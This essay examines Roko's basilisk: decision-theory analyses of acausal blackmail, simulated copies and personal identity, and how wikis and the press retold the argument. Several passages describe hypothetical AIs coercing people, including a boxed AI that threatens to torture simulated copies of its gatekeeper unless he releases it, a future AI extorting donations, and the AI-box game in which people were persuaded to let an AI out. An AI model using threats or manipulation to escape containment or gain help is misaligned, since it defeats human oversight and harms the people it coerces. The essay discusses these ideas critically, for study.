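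Soares and Fallenstein describe a more ordinary case in which the blackmailer does send a message. An AI has made a fortune on the stock market, and a researcher who has its source code can predict it perfectly. The researcher writes a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day, but will release it only if the AI is sure to pay. A causal AI pays, because once the virus is out, losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An AI that chooses the best policy in advance and then sticks to it would refuse, so the researcher does not release the virus.

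Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act you would be happiest to learn you had done, has a similar weakness. This time the AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a company scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and asks the AI for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. An evidential AI that receives the request pays because paying would be a sign that there is no scandal, even though paying has no effect on whether there is one. The researcher can therefore collect the money whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time.

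In the hardest case, the researcher has a copy of the AI's original code, and the AI can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A causal AI won't make itself immune to blackmail, because it thinks the change can't affect what the researcher reads in the old code. If it were sure the virus was coming, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid becoming immune, because an immune AI would refuse the demand and lose $150 million, while an AI that gave in would lose $100 million. Choosing a policy in advance isn't enough here unless the AI also recognizes that the version of itself in the old code will make the same decision.

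Yudkowsky and Nate Soares built both ideas into a successor to timeless decision theory, which they set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In their example, an agent called Fiona receives a blackmail demand. When she imagines refusing, she has to imagine being the kind of agent that refuses, and the blackmailer would never have tried to blackmail such an agent. She therefore refuses, even after receiving the demand. The blackmailer can predict her refusal and so never sends the demand.

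However, if Alice can gain by resolving to ignore threats, Bob might gain by resolving to carry out its threats even against people who ignore them. Each wants the other to treat its resolution as fixed and give way. People on LessWrong call this a commitment race. If neither gives way, Alice loses 1,000 and Bob loses 5. Bob has no reason to be stubborn if Alice will never give way, but it might try if it expected her to back down.

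Refusing is also less reliable if Bob can't predict individuals. RationalWiki's editors argue that an AI unable to foresee your refusal wouldn't have a good enough copy of you to punish. But the AI might not need such a copy to decide on a general policy. If 10 readers in 100 would give in, the AI gains 1,000 by threatening all of them and loses 450 by punishing those who refuse, so the refusers suffer because others would give in. If only 4 would give in, the AI gains 400 and loses 480, so it does better to threaten nobody. Refusing is therefore safer when more people would refuse.

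*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes a worry that its author made this resolution too late, after thinking about the basilisk in detail. The timing should not matter if the predictor is accurate, because Bob would be predicting whether Alice finally pays, not when she made up her mind.

### Rival AIs and Pascal's mugger

In the discussion under Roko's post, Yudkowsky pointed out that you could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI. The worked example can be extended to include a rival that inflicts the same loss of 1,000 on people who donated. If each AI has a 2% chance of existing, a reader who keeps the money has an expected loss of 20. A reader who donates has the same expected loss from the rival, plus the 10 they gave away. The two threats cancel, so the reader does better to keep the money. This is true at any probability, as long as it is the same for both AIs.

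An AI that wants people to help create it seems more natural, and so more likely, than one that punishes them for helping. The worried user adds that rival AIs able to bargain without communicating might cooperate instead of punishing each other's supporters. Even if that's right, donating 10 makes sense only if the first AI is more likely than the second by over one percentage point. If the probabilities are 3% and 2.5%, the expected loss is 30 from keeping the money and 35 from donating. If they are 3% and 1%, the expected loss from donating falls to 20, so donating is the better choice.

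Donors would also find it hard to know which AI their money would help. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross, whom RationalWiki cites, noted that if an AI develops by repeatedly improving itself, people alive today have only a very indirect part in creating the final version. He compared blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother. People who do have some control over the design can choose another one. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had expected a particular design to torture people, "I would just build a different AI instead".

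The AI might also have to take other minds into account. According to RationalWiki, it couldn't prove that it wasn't in a simulation run by a more powerful AI to see whether it would torture anyone. The worried user finds some comfort in a similar idea, that minds capable of acausal bargaining might settle on a rule against harming one another, but fears that humans would be too simple to benefit from it, much as people leave animals out of their agreements. Nobody has any evidence about how such minds would behave.

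Roko later compared the threat with Pascal's wager, relying on the same objection about rivals. But Pascal thought the reward for believing in God was infinite, so even a tiny chance of it would outweigh the finite sacrifices of a religious life. The punishment in Roko's post is terrible but apparently finite, so its probability matters. Roko's AI also demands more than Pascal did, at least in money, and the most it offers in return is not to punish you.

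Yudkowsky's own puzzle, *Pascal's mugging*, is a closer match. In his 2007 version, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. You don't believe the threat, but the number is so large that even a minute chance of its being true seems to make paying worthwhile. In Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he promises Pascal larger and larger rewards until Pascal hands over his wallet.

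An AI could also give in to this kind of threat. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Someone claims to control the infinite universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips across it unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the claim is true could be enough to make the AI comply, so it might change its own goals to become immune to such threats.

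In the worked example, a naive reader pays if the probability of punishment is greater than 10 divided by the size of the punishment. For a punishment of 1,000, the probability must be above 1%, but for a punishment of 1 million, it only has to be above 1 in 100,000. A very large punishment also weakens the objection about rival AIs, because even a tiny difference between their probabilities is enough to justify paying.

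One response is to limit how much any outcome can count. Another is to treat bigger threats as less believable. If a punishment ten times worse is also ten times less likely, the expected loss stays the same, so a reader who wouldn't give in to avoid the smaller punishment has no reason to give in to avoid the larger one.

The worried user rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging because a dangerous AI could arise on this planet within decades, whereas the mugger's powers come from nowhere. That is a good reason to think a superintelligent AI is more likely than a magical mugger, but it has little bearing on whether that AI would punish people for not helping it. The user then repeats the mugger's argument, concluding that even a 0.1% chance would justify helping to speed up AI because nothing matters more than avoiding sufficiently painful torture.

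Roko's scenario also depends on many conditions all being true. RationalWiki lists about a dozen, including that the AI comes to exist, that it can reconstruct you and that it has no better use for its resources. If there were only five conditions, each with a one in three chance of being true if the earlier ones were, the chance of all five would be 1 in 243, or about 0.4%. That is already too low to make the naive reader in the worked example donate.

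### What remains unproved

Yudkowsky's advice lacked a formal proof in 2010, and nobody has found one since. No complete decision theory provably resists every kind of blackmail while still accepting the deals it should. This gap gives anxious readers a reason to keep worrying. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post by LessWrong's moderators for such readers, describes how each explanation of why they needn't worry used to prompt a question about another special case.

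Part of the difficulty is working out what would have happened if an agent had decided differently. Fiona's choice is the result of a fixed computation, so only one choice is mathematically possible, yet she has to consider what would follow from the other. Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory method for this in 2015. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares still don't explain how to calculate the probabilities in such cases. They acknowledge this as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz asks why Fiona can't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses, since that is possible.

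Blackmail is also hard to define. Suppose that Roko's AI punishes no one and instead gives donors a paradise worth 1,000 to them. Donors end up with 990 and everyone else with 0. In the original example, donors end up with −10 and the people the AI punishes with −1,000. Most people would call the paradise an offer and the punishment a threat, yet donating leaves a person 990 better off in both cases, so a reader who looks only at that difference has the same reason to donate.

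To tell them apart, you need to know what the AI would have done if it hadn't been trying to influence anyone. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a LessWrong post, tentatively suggests defining this default by how agents spend their resources. In the default, they would spend less on things they want only as a means to something else. If the AI would have given everyone paradise for its own sake, taking it away from people who didn't donate would then count as a threat. But the post gives no clear way to make this precise.

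Commitment races are unsolved too. Yudkowsky has suggested a partial remedy for two people dividing $10. If you think $5 each is fair and the other person demands $6, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. They then get a little less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding more, but you still usually reach a deal. By the same logic, Alice could give in to Bob slightly less than 1 time in 21 without making the threat profitable.

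This works less well if the two sides disagree about what is fair. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes a similar point about agents that choose their policies before taking new evidence into account. If they start with different beliefs, they may commit to policies that clash. Its author knew of no convincing argument that most superintelligences would end up with beliefs, or ideas of fairness, that let them avoid such clashes.

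A more optimistic post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), proposed that agents should avoid simulating each other until they have made their own commitments. On April 16 of that year, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the method. The author still thought it might stop a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster, but no longer thought resisting acausal influence would be easy.

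Academic philosophers and LessWrong's users also disagree about whether this approach to decisions makes sense. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the debate has reached an impasse. The philosopher William MacAskill considers some of functional decision theory's recommendations a decisive objection to it, and Schwarz, who reviewed the paper on the theory for a journal, calls them "insane". The post tries to resolve the debate by treating the theory as one about commitments.

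None of this shows that Roko was right. Nobody has proved that an agent using timeless decision theory or one of its successors would give in to blackmail. Such a proof would be a reason to look for a better theory, since these theories are meant to help agents do well.

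## Why the pain of a simulated copy is supposed to matter

The AI could punish you in person only if it arrived while you were still alive, so in the usual version of the story it builds a simulated copy of you and tortures the copy. On the ordinary view of what a person is, you would never feel the copy's pain, so it isn't obvious why the threat should make you donate anything.

### Whether Roko wrote about copies

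Roko's central paragraph doesn't mention copies. He seems to have expected the people threatened by the AI to still be alive after the singularity, so it wouldn't have needed to copy them.

LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* also explains the threat without a simulated victim. In its account of the post, the only simulation is a person mentally simulating the AI's source code. Roko thought the AI would single out people who had considered the argument, because they had a better chance of doing this.

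RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* says the AI would punish simulations of donors, but it doesn't quote anything Roko wrote about them. It also says Roko did not use the argument that you might be the simulation yourself. These statements are compatible because an AI could try to frighten you by hurting a copy even if you were certain you were the original.

In the comments under the post, a user called PeerInfinity mentioned "rescue simulations". Another user took up the idea that same July in a LessWrong thread on contrived torture scenarios, describing a future Friendly AI that reruns history with the disasters averted. Roko probably meant to warn people about what would happen to them personally, and the idea of simulated copies came mostly from the discussion around his post.

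### The AI in a box

In February 2010, five months before Roko's post, Stuart Armstrong published "The AI in a box boxes you" on LessWrong. It drew on Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, a role-playing game about whether people could keep a superintelligent AI safe by sealing it in a computer and letting it communicate only by text. Yudkowsky played the AI, and at least two skeptics let him out within two hours. RationalWiki's editors speculate that the basilisk itself may have started as a tactic in this game.

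After Armstrong's gatekeeper, Dave, refuses to let the AI out, it threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It says every copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and have the same experiences he has had since, and that it will torture only the copies that refuse to let it out. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he's outside the box.

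The opening threat depends on Dave caring about his copies, but the closing question could frighten him even if he doesn't.

One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that the philosopher Adam Elga had published a similar puzzle in a 2004 paper, "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief". Dr. Evil is planning to destroy the Earth when he learns from a message that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, which also believes it is Dr. Evil, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think he is just as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and therefore ought to surrender. Elga wasn't entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

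Rolf Nelson had already suggested using simulations against AIs in 2007. People would promise that if they ever built a Friendly AI, it would run simulations of hostile ones. A hostile AI that seemed to have conquered the world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations and might benefit from sparing humanity. Nelson thought the plan had little chance of working but might be worth a try, given what was at stake.

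### The chance of being the original

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander later named Armstrong's idea "simulation capture" in a half-serious post on his blog, Slate Star Codex, about the existence of God. In Alexander's version, the AI made a million copies of you five minutes ago, and all of them are now reading the same message as you.

If an AI runs a million simulated copies of you and you can't tell from your experience which one you are, the chance that you are the original is 1 in 1,000,001. With one copy, it would be 1 in 2. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation* uses a trillion simulated people, which makes the chance about one in a trillion.

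All these figures assume that the AI is telling the truth about the copies. Suppose you think there's a 1% chance that it has made a million of them. Elga's rule divides your belief equally among the 1,000,001 people who would share your experience if the AI were telling the truth, but it doesn't make the AI's claim more likely. The chance that you're a copy is then 1% × 1,000,000/1,000,001, or just under 1%. However many copies the AI claims to have made, this chance can't rise above 1% unless you start to trust the AI more.

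Some philosophers use a different rule, which also weights each possibility by the number of people in your position it contains. The 1% chance that the AI is honest then counts a million and one times, and the 99% chance that it's lying counts once, so the chance that you're a copy comes to about 99.99%. This rule makes Armstrong's AI far more frightening, and it lets the AI win the argument just by naming a larger number, much like the mugger who threatens Pascal, unless you find larger numbers harder to believe.

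Alexander also suggested that if consciousness is a mathematical object, there may be no such thing as two separate copies of the same consciousness. A million exact copies of you would then share your single stream of experience, and once the AI made them slightly different from the original, 99.9999% of you would be inside the computer.

A commenter on Slate Star Codex thought this gave consciousness too much mystical power. Suppose a friend near Alpha Centauri, more than four light years away, keeps creating and destroying perfect replicas of you. If you became less conscious whenever a replica appeared, people on Earth could in principle detect the change immediately, and your friend could use it to send messages faster than light.

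### What Dave should do

If Dave is a copy, pressing the button to release the AI spares him a thousand years of torture and has no effect on the outside world, because his button isn't connected to anything real. If he's the original, releasing the AI could be a catastrophe. He can't choose separately for the two cases, because all the copies reason exactly as he does and will press the button if he does.

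Yudkowsky replied that he always pressed the reset button in such situations and would therefore never find himself in one. He meant that an AI able to simulate him would foresee the reset and have no reason to make the threat. This didn't depend on switching the AI off in time, since it might have finished torturing the copies before he read the message. He also thought the right answer was obviously to ignore all blackmail, as he would tell Roko in July, but he didn't know how to derive it. According to a whiteboard note that another user recalled from the institute's house, the institute did not negotiate with "counterfactual terrorists".

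Armstrong's AI has some advantages over Roko's. It can talk to Dave before he makes his final decision, so his fear of being a copy may persuade him to let it out of the box. Roko's AI could start running copies only after the originals had donated or kept their money, and a copy that donated could give only simulated money.

There would probably be fewer copies, too. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that an AI like Roko's will exist and make one copy of each reader to relive the moment of deciding whether to donate. By Elga's rule, the chance that you are the copy is half of that, or 1 in 1,000. It would be higher if the AI repeated the simulation many times, but the AI would need a reason to do that.

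### Three reasons to care about a copy

Suppose Alice believes that a future AI will torture a simulated copy of her unless she donates. She might think the copy would be her, and that she would feel its pain. She might suspect that she is already the copy, and that the AI will start torturing her if she keeps her money. Or she might think the copy would be someone else, but still not want the AI to torture them.

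Alice is afraid for herself if she thinks that she will become the copy or that she may already be one. Only her concern for the copy as another person is moral. People often confuse these reasons, but an argument that removes Alice's fear may leave her with just as much reason to object to what Bob is doing.

All three reasons assume that a simulated mind can feel. If it can't, Bob can't hurt the copy, and Alice would know that she wasn't the copy, because she has feelings.

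### Would the copy be you?

The usual reasoning, as Tom Chivers explains it in his book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, is that a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you, so making one would amount to bringing you back to life. West Coast Stat Views (2026) reproduces the passage in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*.

RationalWiki attributes a strong form of this view to Yudkowsky. On his view, a copy of you is as much you as the original, rather than a separate person who starts out identical to you and immediately begins to differ, and you should care about what happens to it accordingly. RationalWiki's editors trace the idea to 1990s discussions on the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky was a regular. They consider it an arbitrary choice, and a risky one because it gives anyone who can copy you a good deal of power over you.

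On this view, Alice has two futures if she decides not to donate. In one, she keeps her money and grows old. In the other, she wakes up in Bob's computer with the same memories and is tortured. Both futures continue the pattern of her mind, so she has reason to dread the second even if Bob starts the copy centuries after her death.

Many people deny that a simulated copy's pain should matter to them. One of Alexander's commenters said you could punch a billion copies of him in the face a billion times and he would never have a bloody lip. Another said he cared about his future self because he would become that person, but he would never experience what a copy experiences.

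A neuroscience PhD student in the same discussion thought this gave too much weight to the body. If consciousness consists of information, you identify with your future self mainly because that person will have your memories, and a copy could have them too. Caring about a copy would then be about as justified as caring about yourself next year. An unbroken stream of experience might distinguish your future self from a copy, but anesthesia breaks that stream, and few people think they wake up from an operation as someone else. The student also doubted that any fact could settle whether people ought to care about their copies.

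In the thread on contrived torture scenarios, one user imagined a Friendly AI that knows a child died on a train track long ago and runs simulations in which the child survives. Another user objected that the simulations might add happy children to the world, but even a superintelligence can't change the fact that the child died. If that's right, torturing a simulated Alice can't punish the Alice who kept her money.

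If the copies really are the same people, the AI's motive is weaker, as RationalWiki points out. Roko's AI is supposed to be in a hurry because people die every day before it can save them. If it can bring Alice back to punish her, it should also be able to bring back the people it was too late to save. Their deaths would then not be permanent losses, though the AI would still have reasons to want an early start, such as preventing human extinction and sparing people years of suffering.

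RationalWiki goes too far in claiming that the whole premise is meaningless without this view of identity. Alice could reject the view and still worry that she was the copy, or that the copy would suffer.

### Rebuilding the dead

Even if a perfect copy of you would be you, the AI would still have to make one. According to RationalWiki, the AI would need an enormous amount of information about you that no longer existed, and recovering it would mean reversing entropy, the tendency of physical systems to become more disordered. When a brain decays, the details of its wiring scatter into the surroundings.

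The AI might have very little data from which to copy a person. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, so describing each one with a single byte would take 100 terabytes. Someone who left behind 10 million words of emails and forum posts, at six bytes per word, would have left 60 megabytes, less than a millionth as much.

This exaggerates the problem somewhat, since human brains have a lot in common and an AI could fill in many details from other people. But it couldn't fill in whatever made Alice different from everyone else who might have written the same posts. A LessWrong reader made a similar objection to Armstrong's AI, comparing reconstructing a person from small talk to compressing a high-definition movie into a few hundred bytes.

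The objection doesn't help everyone. An AI that arrived in your lifetime could scan your brain, and it might be able to scan the brain of someone who had been frozen after death in the hope of revival. For most of the dead, though, the AI could at best produce a character based on them. West Coast Stat Views asks whether you would be terrified to learn that someone might torture such a character in a computer simulation. Most people presumably wouldn't be, at least not for their own safety.

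Missing data is less comforting if you worry that you are already the copy, because you can't compare your memories with the original's and wouldn't notice if the AI had invented half of them. The simulated people in Vice's version remember ordinary lives and don't suspect that their world isn't real, but they aren't copies of the reader. One of Armstrong's commenters observed that you might be a simulation without being a close approximation of anybody.

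But if the copies are inaccurate, the AI can learn very little from their decisions about what real people did. It might run them for some other reason, but Alice has no particular reason to expect the simulation to end in punishment. One commenter proposed exploiting this uncertainty by promising that, if you ever build a superintelligent AI, you'll have it simulate you at the moment of the threat and reward every copy that refuses to give in. If 99 million of these copies existed alongside the original and the million copies in Alexander's version, the chance of being one of the copies the boxed AI was threatening would fall to about 1%.

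The user who wrote about rescue simulations was making fun of this sort of reasoning. It would imply that if something terrible is about to happen to you, you should relax, because you're probably in a simulation where an AI will prevent it. It would also imply that if something terrible has already happened, that is evidence that nobody will ever build a Friendly AI.

### An accurate copy would refuse too

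RationalWiki also uses the problem of making an accurate copy to support the advice to ignore blackmail. If Alice refuses to give in, an accurate copy of her refuses too, and Bob has no reason to threaten her. If the copy gives in, it isn't accurate, so it isn't Alice and she needn't fear for herself. RationalWiki suggests that you act as if you were already in the simulation and ignore the threat.

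This is reassuring only if you really would refuse. An accurate copy of someone who gives in to threats will also give in, so Bob would learn that threats work on that person.

The argument also treats a copy as either accurate or useless. Your friends can often predict whether you'll give money to a stranger, though they couldn't come close to reconstructing your mind. Bob might predict Alice's refusal from a rough model that nobody would mistake for her. Or he might have an excellent copy that differs from Alice only in this one decision. If the copy shared almost all her memories, someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view of identity might not find the difference very comforting.

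And an inaccurate copy might still suffer. Showing that it isn't Alice only shows that Bob is torturing someone else.

### The copy as someone else

If Alice is worried about the copy for its own sake, the victim doesn't need to resemble her. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user whom RationalWiki quotes, illustrated acausal blackmail with an AI called Egbert that will torture puppies unless a man in New York buys the complete works of the science-fiction writer Robert Sheckley. The man never meets Egbert and is in no danger, but he might buy the books out of concern for the puppies, which doesn't depend on any theory of personal identity.

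Compassion can make you easier to blackmail. One of Armstrong's readers worried that an unfriendly AI could extort a Friendly AI by threatening to torture simulated people, while an AI that cared only about paperclips would be immune. Another user replied that somebody could blackmail the paperclip AI too, by threatening to destroy its paperclips. A sensible AI of either kind would ignore the threat.

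Refusing to release the AI is harder to defend when the victims are other people. If Dave refuses and the AI carries out its threat against even a million copies, they will endure a billion years of torture between them. One commenter answered that the copies should also have a say. They share Dave's values, so if he would accept torture to save the world from a hostile AI, so would they. That is a reasonable answer for exact copies of Dave, but it wouldn't justify sacrificing a million strangers or puppies.

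RationalWiki compares simulated torture to sticking pins in a voodoo doll, which hurts only people who believe in it. The comparison fits Alice's fear that she will feel the copy's pain, but it doesn't fit the copy's own pain if the copy is conscious, because a doll doesn't feel the pins. West Coast Stat Views separates the two issues. It concedes that it might be unsettling if simulated characters were conscious, but sees no reason to be more upset because one of them has your name.

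### Mind crime

Yudkowsky was concerned about simulated people long before anyone used them to threaten donors. In 2004 he worried that CEV might require models detailed enough to be people. He returned to the problem in "Nonperson Predicates", a December 2008 essay on Overcoming Bias. An AI trying to understand you might test a huge number of detailed models of your mind and discard the ones that didn't fit. If the models were conscious, the AI would be creating and killing people in the process.

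Yudkowsky proposed that the AI test each program before running it. The test would either establish that the program was not a person or leave the question open, and the AI would run only programs that passed. The test could fail to clear some harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that was a person. Yudkowsky didn't know how to write such a test, though it might be easier than working out what consciousness is.

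In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the name *mind crime* to serious wrongs done to minds inside a computer, such as hurting simulated people. He imagined an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to study human psychology, experiments on them and destroys them once it has learned what it wanted, much as scientists kill laboratory rats. He thought this could have far more victims than any genocide in history.

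This AI doesn't have to be cruel, and it isn't trying to influence anybody. Its victims could be copies of real people or people it made up. Nobody outside the computer has to find out about them, so there may be no blackmail and no frightened reader.

Bostrom also described two possible motives for mind crime. A superintelligence might threaten to mistreat conscious simulations to blackmail people outside the simulation, or it might create them to make people unsure whether they were simulations themselves. Armstrong's AI makes essentially these two threats to Dave.

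Whether the AI has wronged a simulated person depends little on whether its blackmail succeeds. If Bob is bluffing and never makes a copy of Alice, she may donate out of fear, but he has wronged no simulated person. If he makes a conscious copy to find out whether she would donate, terrifies it and then deletes it, he has arguably wronged the copy even if Alice never hears of him. If he tortures a copy after Alice ignores him, the copy suffers even though the threat failed.

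## How wikis and the press retold the argument

While the ban lasted, LessWrong's users couldn't explain Roko's argument on their own forum or say why they rejected it. For the first couple of years, people who heard about the forbidden post and wanted to know what was in it mostly had to rely on RationalWiki.

### RationalWiki's article

Skeptics founded RationalWiki in 2007 in response to Conservapedia, a conservative Christian rival to Wikipedia. Its editors like to mix refutation with mockery. They first mentioned the basilisk in their general article about LessWrong. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, they then started getting emails from distressed LessWrong readers who wanted help with an idea that their forum refused to discuss, so they wrote a separate article. David Gerard, a system administrator who edited RationalWiki and also posted on LessWrong, was working on the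 article by early 2013 and returned to it hundreds of times over the years.

Part of the article is for frightened readers. It gives reasons why the threat fails, suggests talking to sensible people who don't read LessWrong, and recommends a therapist for anxiety that arguments can't relieve. Other parts make fun of the forum. The editors suggest, for instance, that much of the article will make more sense if readers replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer".

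RationalWiki also kept a copy of the deleted post, which made the site hard to avoid as a source. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a 2018 paper by the anthropologist Beth Singler, cites that copy for Roko's own words. Singler could also use LessWrong's wiki page, which LessWrong didn't publish until it lifted the ban in October 2015. By then journalists had been writing about the basilisk for three years without an official account to consult.

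RationalWiki's editors were more careful than many later writers and made clear that the AI in the argument was the Friendly one. By 2021 their article said that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorsed the basilisk, although they endorsed almost all of its premises. But the article gave simulated copies a much larger part than Roko had. In its summary, the AI may arrive centuries after someone's death, so it deduces from first principles what that person was like and punishes a simulation of them. A reader who knew the argument only from RationalWiki could easily assume that punishing simulations was Roko's main idea.

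### From rumor to news

The name "Roko's basilisk" first appeared on LessWrong in February 2011 but was slow to spread. The earliest press report that RationalWiki cites is by Nitasha Tiku of the New York technology news site BetaBeat, dated 25 July 2012. Tiku passed on a rumor that LessWrong had removed the discussion after a reader had a nervous breakdown. Google searches for the name began to rise in late 2012, and in February 2013 Charles Stross wrote about the argument on his blog under the title "Roko's Basilisk wants YOU".

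MetaFilter, a site where members share and discuss links, began discussing the story on 15 June 2014 in a thread called *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). Most of the opening post came from RationalWiki's article. The post described LessWrong readers who had suffered serious distress, and others who were trying to erase every trace of themselves so that no future AI could copy and torture them. The poster jokingly warned that anyone new to the subject, or at least "a perfect future simulation" of them, might now be in danger of eternal torture.

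MetaFilter's members therefore read a version of the argument that was about copies, and many of their objections were too. One member asked why anybody should care what happens to a future copy, and another answered that you might already be the copy. Thirty-five minutes after the thread opened, a third pasted in Stuart Armstrong's story about Dave and the AI in a box, introducing it with "In other words", as if Armstrong and Roko had made the same argument. Another member doubted that a malevolent AI would sit through 35 dull years of a simulated life before starting the torture.

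One member, Jonathan Livengood, tried to work out what the argument was. Livengood found a theory of personal identity, a claim about how well an AI could simulate people, and a claim that the AI would gain something by torturing the dead, but couldn't see how they fitted together. The argument in Roko's post needed only something like the last claim, that the AI would have a reason to punish people.

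Another member found it odd that people who believed in the threat would cover their tracks instead of trying to stop anyone from building the AI. Roko had drawn much the same conclusion when he urged the institute to give up CEV. The opening post didn't mention this, so the commenter unknowingly used Roko's point against people who supposedly agreed with him.

One early commenter wrote that LessWrong's users were about as rational as Scientologists are scientific, and the comment received 61 favorites. A more sympathetic member compared this to judging MetaFilter by the ugliest argument in its history.

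### David Auerbach's article in Slate

The online magazine Slate published the best-known retelling a month later, on 17 July 2014. In *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time*, David Auerbach (2014) introduced the basilisk as an internet urban legend like Slender Man, a faceless monster from online horror stories. He warned readers that reading on might condemn them to eternal torment. They could not escape even by dying, because the AI would resurrect them and start the torture again.

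Auerbach called the basilisk "evil" in his opening paragraph and "somewhat malevolent" when discussing Roko's post. Both descriptions miss Roko's point, because he was objecting to the Singularity Institute's well-meaning AI, and an evil AI torturing people would be no reason to doubt CEV.

Slate's article quotes much of Yudkowsky's furious reply, including the capital letters, but leaves out his advice that everyone ignore all acausal blackmail. Someone who read only that extract could reasonably conclude that he had no answer to the threat and was simply terrified of it.

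Auerbach explained the threat using Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory, which he called an article of faith on LessWrong. In his version of the problem, an alien offers the boxes and its supercomputer makes the prediction. In a twist adapted from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, the alien opens box B, shows you that it is empty, and jeers at you. According to Auerbach, timeless decision theory still tells you to take only box B, because the computer has to simulate you to make its prediction. You may be the simulated version, and your choice may decide whether the real you gets a million dollars.

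Auerbach then imagined the basilisk offering you two boxes. Taking box A means devoting your life to creating the AI. If you take only box B, it contains eternal torment, because the AI wanted you to take both. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes costs you a million dollars, but in Auerbach's version it is the only way to stay safe. You can't ignore the offer, because you may already be in the AI's simulation.

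This retelling is easy to follow, which probably helped the story spread, but it is closer to Armstrong's argument than to Roko's. Auerbach wrote that a rational AI would blackmail people who could be persuaded to help it, but he didn't address the most doubtful step, which is whether the AI would carry out the threat.

Auerbach got some things right that other writers missed. He explained that Yudkowsky censored the subject because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected the AI to exist. He also told readers they had nothing to fear unless they accepted a series of assumptions. He claimed that at least some LessWrong members accepted them, but he didn't name or count any.

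The article also reported that Yudkowsky had compared the basilisk to the Necronomicon, the book of forbidden knowledge in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. The comparison followed a remark about a man who learns the truth about the world and goes insane, which made Yudkowsky sound as if he thought the idea could drive its readers insane too. Three days later he explained the comparison in a comment, quoted by RationalWiki, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. His point was that nobody had the forbidden knowledge, because you would have to know a good deal about Lovecraft's monster Cthulhu before it tried to eat your soul, and nobody on Earth knew that much about the AI.

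Near the end of the article, Auerbach suggested that belief in the basilisk might simply be a "referendum on autism", a phrase he credited to a friend. He didn't explain it, but it probably means that people take the argument seriously because they are autistic. He gave no evidence for this. Even if it were true, it wouldn't count against the argument, because whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on the diagnosis of the person who accepts it.

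Auerbach's more serious charge was about morality. He worried less about the basilisk than about "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality". His example was Yudkowsky's claim that it would be better to torture one person for 50 years than to let a vast enough number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Applying this reasoning to himself, Auerbach wrote that if his article destroyed readers' minds and delayed a Friendly AI, the harm would far outweigh any good he might do in his life. He closed by begging "Almighty Eliezer" not to torture him. He was also uneasy that rich technology investors were giving money and prestige to people with such views, although he doubted that papers and conferences would ever produce either a basilisk or a benevolent machine god.

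Yudkowsky had chosen torture over dust specks in 2007, so the charge had a basis. Many people find that conclusion repellent. Roko had a similar worry about an AI that reasoned this way, but Slate didn't tell its readers that.

### How the versions differ

Business Insider's 2014 version ended with the moral that you had better help the robots improve the world, because otherwise they will kill you for getting in the way. The robots still mean well, as they did in Roko's post, but the moral leaves out the donors, the torture and the simulated copies. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a 2020 blog post, keeps the benevolent AI and brings back the copy as a clone.

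| Version | Who the AI punishes | Whether it punishes a copy | Why | What readers should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roko, 2010 | Donors who knew about existential risk and gave too little | Not in the central paragraph | To make people give more, so that a good singularity becomes likelier | The institute should replace CEV; meanwhile, buy a lottery ticket |
| RationalWiki, 2021 text | People who knew the importance of the task and didn't help enough | Yes, a simulation | Every day of delay costs lives | The argument asks for belief or money, but people should ignore the threat |
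| MetaFilter, 2014 | Anyone who has heard of the basilisk | Yes, "a perfect future simulation" | The opening post gives no reason | LessWrong's users have some very strange worries |
| Slate, 2014 | People who don't help create the AI | The AI resurrects the dead, and readers may already be simulations | To force people to help create it | The threat is harmless to most people, but its believers' morality is worrying |
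| Business Insider, 2014 | People who don't help the robots | Not in its moral | They held back the robots' good work | Help the robots |
| *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, 2020 | People who don't help build a benevolent AI | Yes, a clone | To coerce people into doing the right thing | The idea seems absurd to most people |

Roko's rule applied to people who already cared about existential risk and had money to give. In most retellings, the AI threatens anyone who has heard of it, which makes a better story because it includes the reader. The change also removes much of the injustice that bothered Roko, because people who ignored the problem no longer escape.

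The punishment also grew. Roko wrote of a "living hell" and didn't say how long it would last. Armstrong's AI threatened each copy with a thousand subjective years of torture. Tom Chivers's book describes billions of subjective years, in a passage that West Coast Stat Views reproduced in July 2026. Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs, who chose the passage, introduced the basilisk to his own audience as a "belief" and gave no sign that its author had meant it as an objection.

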